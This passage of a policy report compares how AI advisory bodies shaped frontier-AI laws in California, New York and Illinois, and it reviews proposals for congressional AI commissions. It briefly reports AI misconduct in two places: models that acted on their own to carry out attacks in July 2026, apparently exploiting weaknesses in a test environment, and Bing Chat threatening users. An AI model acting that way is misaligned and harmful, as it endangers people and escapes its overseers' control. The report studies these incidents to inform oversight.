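Whether a bill was already moving explains more of the differences in how quickly advice became law. NSCAI had the yearly defence bill, and California's working group had SB 53. Attaching advice to a larger bill is risky, though, unless that bill is almost certain to pass. Canada's AI rules lapsed with the privacy bill that contained them.

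One-party control alone does not predict much. Newsom and Lamont both blocked bills by fellow Democrats, and Labour has not introduced its promised law despite a large majority in the House of Commons. Divided control can still prevent a law, as in Virginia, and so can the Senate's 60-vote requirement. But in these cases, disagreement between a governor and legislators of the same party was as much of an obstacle as disagreement between parties.

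The explanation that fits the most cases is that governments adopted the advice that required the least of companies. Legislators in California, Colorado and Connecticut kept disclosure duties and dropped more demanding ones, such as audits and the duty to prevent discrimination. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, although companies do not yet have to meet its strict requirements for high-risk uses.

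Modesty alone does not get advice enacted, as the House task force's record shows. Advice can also become modest because commissioners seek the unanimity that Tama recommends. More than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous reports, and he considers unanimity a powerful signal to politicians. New York City's task force reached consensus partly by replacing specific proposals with general ones, which left little for a legislator to enact. By contrast, one leader of the Solarium staff told FDD that recommendations had to be specific enough for people to disagree with them. The commission then tried to settle those disagreements before publishing.

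### Why the comparison can't prove a cause

PoliticsHome observes that some British ministers commission a review to build support for a change they have already chosen, while others want to postpone a difficult decision. It gives the example of an airports commission that the government asked not to report until after the 2015 election. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame, but avoid appointing them when handing authority to experts looks riskier than keeping it.

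Politicians' existing intentions can make AI advisory groups look more or less effective than they are. Laws were fairly likely in the EU and California before their expert groups started work, so the groups may get credit for decisions that politicians had already partly made. A body that a government appoints to delay a decision may fail however good its advice is. Tama controlled for several differences between commissions but could not observe everything that a president or Congress privately intended.

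Legislators in different American states also borrowed clauses from one another and coordinated their bills, so the 15 bodies provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would.

Some of the classifications could reasonably go the other way. If Colorado's mandate counts as broad, the success rate for narrow mandates falls from four in seven to three in six, and the rate for broad ones rises from five in eight to six in nine. The sponsor pattern is the same either way, but it relies on judging after the event who was "ready".

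The times to law are also biased because they include only bodies whose advice became law. Canada's task force has no time to law, so it does not raise the median however long its advice goes unused. *Explaining the Timeliness of Implementation of Truth Commission Recommendations* addresses a similar problem with survival analysis, a statistical method that can include cases where the event has not happened yet. Applying it to AI bodies would require many more of them, with a record of each recommendation and the date a government adopted it.

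## Whether studying first delayed or enabled frontier-AI oversight

California asked experts for advice before it passed its frontier-model law. New York and Illinois passed theirs without a comparable study, yet the main duties in those laws start a year later than California's. A study can still delay or weaken rules, and scholars disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI.

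### The case for studying first

Legislators who act early may write the wrong measure into law. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, identified dangerous models by computing power and training cost. Critics feared that the bill had no way to add other measures as the technology changed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It might then have covered models no longer near the frontier while missing small ones trained more efficiently. The EU had a similar problem when negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act.

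California's study did little to fix this, since SB 53 kept the computing threshold even though the working group had advised against relying on it alone. The think tank AEI makes a better version of the argument, about the type of rule rather than the threshold. It favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed technical rules can. A duty to publish test results should stay useful longer than a duty to run one particular test.

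A second argument is that evidence helps governments choose rules that work. Rishi Bommasani and 19 other academics, including the three leaders of California's working group, made this case in July 2025. They wanted policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools. If a search engine gives an amateur the same help with a pathogen as a chatbot does, restricting the chatbot achieves little, and it may be better to regulate the companies that sell biological materials.

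Like California's working group, these academics wanted more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. They did not ask governments to wait, and they suggested "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to a given piece of evidence. Such rules let people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. California's proposed reserve power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors) works this way.

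Singer and colleagues think SB 53 eases the "evidence dilemma". Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Brookings likewise describes the disclosures as a source of information for future policy.

The third argument, a political one, is that a report by respected experts can make a difficult vote easier to defend. Newsom did sign a frontier bill after getting such a report. But New York's legislature passed its bill without one, and Illinois lawmakers approved theirs overwhelmingly. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 before the study, so it was the governor who needed persuading.

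### The case against waiting for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that legislators who demand too much evidence before they act may never get it. Companies hold much of what legislators need to know and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company dealt with the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers learned little from the episode.

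The existing evidence is also biased towards harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can spot openly hateful sentences much more easily than subtle prejudice, and they cannot measure disasters that have not happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record made it easier to discount safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the people who call for more evidence. They cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, as California's working group later did, because those companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, who also helped lead California's working group. The article later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations, and the academics'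 2025 statement named Li's company. Legislators should know about such ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

The paper's most useful contribution is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the documents and reports a government uses to find out whether it needs a ban.

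One paper lists 15 measures that a government could adopt without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. These include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess them, documenting any shutdown procedures and reporting incidents. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

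Documentation can also change how companies behave. Lawyers sometimes warn engineers not to put a known danger in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. A duty to record and disclose risks makes that advice harder to follow. Developers may worry that their disclosures will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this will happen only if the information persuades policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

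They underestimate the cost of process rules, though. Their list includes outside risk assessments, which few evaluators are qualified to do. A yearly audit by someone who can't judge a frontier model would cost money and produce little evidence. The shortage of evaluators is a reason to start this duty later than the others, as Illinois has done, but not to omit it.

### Which parts of SB 1047 could have waited

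By mid-2025 the two camps were fairly close. Both wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and outsiders to check them, but they still disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it goes further.

SB 1047 combined substantive and process rules. Its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model was substantive, so the lack of agreed evidence was a fair reason to postpone it. The bill's safety plans, outside audits and incident reports were mostly process rules. They would have supplied some of the better evidence Newsom requested, so his request was a poor reason to delay them. But a California governor can't veto only part of a bill like this one, so the veto blocked the process rules along with the ban.

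SB 53 later restored much of what the veto had removed. It contains versions of at least six of the 15 measures: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans for managing risks, descriptions of security, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It does not require outside assessments.

### New York: no study, but a similar retreat

New York had no advisory body on frontier models. Governor Hochul had vetoed a proposed AI study commission in 2023, and the state's 2019 commission had finished its term long before legislators took up frontier models. Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025, five days before California's working group published its final report.

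That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) compared the two states' bills that September, when neither governor had signed one.

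Newsom signed SB 53 first, and Hochul then used it as her model. The changes she agreed with legislators replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from the California law and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and publish yearly reports, whereas California relies on its emergency services office and the Attorney General.

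The changes made in New York's final negotiations also delayed the law by about nine months, with no study involved. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after signing, or around March 2026, since Governor Hochul signed it in December. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

### Illinois: a copied law with an audit added

Illinois copied New York and California more openly. Its law, SB 315, uses nearly the same definitions, duties and enforcement as theirs, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Developers must publish information about their safety practices and report incidents, and only the state's attorney general can sue them for violations. KPMG (2026) confirms that Illinois enacted the law in mid-2026 and based it on the other two states' laws.

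Illinois created a task force on generative AI in 2023, but its assignment mainly covered consumer information, schools, public services, civil rights, jobs and cybersecurity. Much of Illinois's frontier law was borrowed from other states, which suggests that the task force contributed little to it. California's working group probably had more influence on the Illinois law, because its advice helped shape SB 53.

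Illinois went further in one respect by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits, which advocates had failed to keep in either of the earlier laws. Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028. MultiState points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California's legislators briefly added an audit requirement to SB 53 that would have started in 2030.

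OpenAI supports this spread of similar state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", as the basis for a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of preparing a separate product for each state. If so, Illinois's audits may benefit people outside the state. However, KPMG warns that federal officials may challenge or override state AI laws.

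More states may require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should do so. This consensus is narrower than the one SB 1047's supporters wanted, because a developer can publish a framework that still permits a dangerous release.

### The delay in months

The table compares the dates in SB 1047 with the date the first similar duty begins in any American state. The duties are not identical, so the last column gives the time each subject went without a comparable rule.

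| Duty in SB 1047 | Would have begun | First similar state duty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, partly public | January 2025 | SB 53, January 2026 | 12 months |
| Whistleblower protection | January 2025 | SB 53, January 2026 | 12 months |
| Incident reports | January 2025 | SB 53, January 2026 | 12 months |
| A 72-hour deadline for those reports | January 2025 | RAISE Act, January 2027 | 24 months |
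| Yearly outside audits | January 2026 | Illinois SB 315, 2028 | At least 24 months |
| Ability to shut a model down | January 2025 | None | Never enacted |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | January 2025 | None | Never enacted |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | January 2025 | None | Never enacted |

The veto caused California's 12-month delay, not the experts' study. Newsom rejected SB 1047 at the end of September 2024, after that year's legislative session had ended. Legislators could not normally pass a replacement until 2025, and an ordinary law passed then would take effect in January 2026. The working group finished in time for Wiener to amend SB 53 during the 2025 session. A replacement drafted without a study would therefore probably have taken effect on the same date, unless legislators had made it effective immediately.

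The gap was also smaller for developers that sold their models in Europe. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, seven months after SB 1047's duties would have begun, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. American state officials still had no right to the same information.

The three missing duties matter more than the delays, because a developer can still start publishing safety plans a year late. California's legislators have revived the shutdown requirement in AB 1, but the ban on release has failed twice, first with Newsom's veto and then with Hochul's amendments.

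### Postponing, weakening and enabling

A study can postpone a bill, lead to a weaker replacement or make a later law possible. The evidence for each outcome comes from different places.

Australia is the clearest case of postponement, because its Productivity Commission advised the government to wait. The government dropped its proposed guardrails four months later, although the minister behind them had already lost his post.

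The effect of studying first is harder to judge in Congress. The Senate working group and the House task force spent much of 2023 and 2024 studying AI without producing a frontier bill, which fits the complaint that legislators use studies to avoid decisions. However, a bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and members disagreed about what it should require, so the studies may not have delayed legislation.

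In California, the promise of a study may have made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047, because he could reject the bill while still appearing to act. If so, that promise contributed to the delay before the experts had written anything. No public evidence shows whether he would have signed the bill without this option.

Legislators would probably have written bills milder than SB 1047 even if California had not appointed its experts. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047, which could suggest that the experts' study weakened the rules, but New York's bill lost similar provisions without a study. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the move in several states from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, so opposition to that bill explains much of the change.

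California's study could still have weakened New York's law indirectly. Once California had a law, SB 53, that its governor and several large developers accepted, Hochul had an alternative to her own state's stricter text. New York still went beyond SB 53 by keeping its shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois did so by adding audits.

The evidence best supports the view that studying first enabled oversight. California's disclosure rules followed the working group's report within weeks, and New York and Illinois then copied much of California's SB 53. Singer and colleagues also credit SB 53 with inspiring both states' laws, although some of them worked on the 2025 report and have an interest in its success. The law's light duties and support from companies also helped it spread, and might have been enough without the experts.

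Illinois's audits are a test of whether studying first enabled oversight. California's experts called independent evaluation essential, but the state's legislators removed audits from SB 53. Illinois adopted them the following year. The experts' report could have helped by giving advocates a respected source to quote, but the idea didn't originate there, since SB 1047 had included audits before the experts began work.

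Separating these effects would require knowing what California would have done without its working group. Newsom might have signed a disclosure bill in 2025 anyway, or he might have vetoed another strict bill and left the state without a law for longer. SB 1047 might also have faced lawsuits or federal opposition had he signed it. Comparing the three states can't establish which of these would have happened, because the states copied one another.

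It is equally hard to tell whether earlier rules would have prevented the July 2026 attacks by OpenAI's models. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That arguably fits the attacks better than SB 53's definition, so California might have received a report within 72 hours, though only after the attacks had happened. An audit in early 2026 might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, or it might have checked only whether the company was following a plan that overlooked them.

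### New federal bodies

Several people proposed new study bodies for Congress in autumn 2026, and most of them wanted rules at the same time. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser and a senior fellow at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called for a bipartisan commission with six months to make its first report (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026). It would bring together leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, AI developers and independent experts.

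It would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and which abilities does it need to build?
- What duties should developers and deployers have, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird would adopt some rules before the answers are known, and argues that the government should immediately require independent reviewers inside the labs and its own safety review of models. Casper and colleagues similarly put process rules first, though a government review could become substantive if officials had the power to block a release.

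Baird's main precedents are the commissions that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a private task force, which within six months had set out how intelligence agencies should share information. Agencies began acting on the advice before the official 9/11 Commission, and Congress later wrote some of it into law. The example suggests that six months can be enough to produce advice the government will act on, but those recommendations were mainly about how the government should organise itself.

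The Cold War precedent Baird cites, the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, is less encouraging because it scored slightly below the median for impact in Jordan Tama's study. But Baird's proposal would include committee leaders as members, giving the commission potential sponsors from the beginning, an advantage that mattered in the earlier AI cases.

Another option is a joint select committee, a temporary committee of House and Senate members. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes one to deal with automated AI research, which the think tank considers a threat urgent enough for decisive action. Its members would be legislators, so they could introduce bills themselves. The committee's power would depend on the rules Congress gave it, because many select committees can investigate but can't send legislation to the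 floor.

Congress has sometimes given such committees much more power. In 2011 it created a joint select committee on the federal deficit and promised a quick vote, without amendments, on any plan the committee approved. It also scheduled automatic spending cuts in case the committee failed. Despite the promised vote, the 12 members could not agree, so the cuts eventually took effect.

Senators made similar proposals. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted the committee because Congress was struggling to keep up with AI. After the November election, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea of a select committee, which would work alongside the existing ones, in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly"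 and asked for a plan for regulation on the next leader's first day. He wanted the plan to support outside evaluation and consider a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, answered with a plan for both rules and study. He would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, including measures to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable, while a joint committee considered longer-term rules. He called for "enforceable guardrails today" (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Even with 56 seats, the highest figure Hickenlooper mentioned, Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass most bills.

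### Whether the time for study has passed

Some legislators think another study would come too late. In September 2026 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push in the House for immediate regulation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). He had served on the House task force that recommended small steps less than two years earlier. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported the same month that another House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

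The likely timing supports them. If Congress created Baird's commission in January 2027, the first report would arrive in July, after the spring date by which Baird wanted the new Congress to be ready. California took 12 months from appointing its working group to signing a law, and at that pace Congress would have a law in January 2028. At the pace of the NSCAI, whose advice concerned duties on government that were less disputed, it would take until about spring 2029.

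A commission would also repeat a lot of work. California's two expert reports, the British business committee's report and the laws in three states already cover outside evaluation, incident reporting and safety plans. Congress could copy those provisions now, as Illinois did. Less settled subjects, such as how to detect dangerous recursive self-improvement and what evidence should trigger a limit on it, still need study, but that is a much smaller assignment than Baird's four questions.

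Pairing immediate rules with a longer study is a sensible compromise if both pass. Creating a committee is politically easy for legislators, whereas binding rules face opposition from companies and perhaps a presidential veto. Congress could make it less tempting to pass only the study by writing default duties that take effect on a fixed date unless it adopts something else. Those duties would still have to survive negotiations. In 2017, New York City's council started with a bill that would have made agencies publish source code but ended up creating only a task force.
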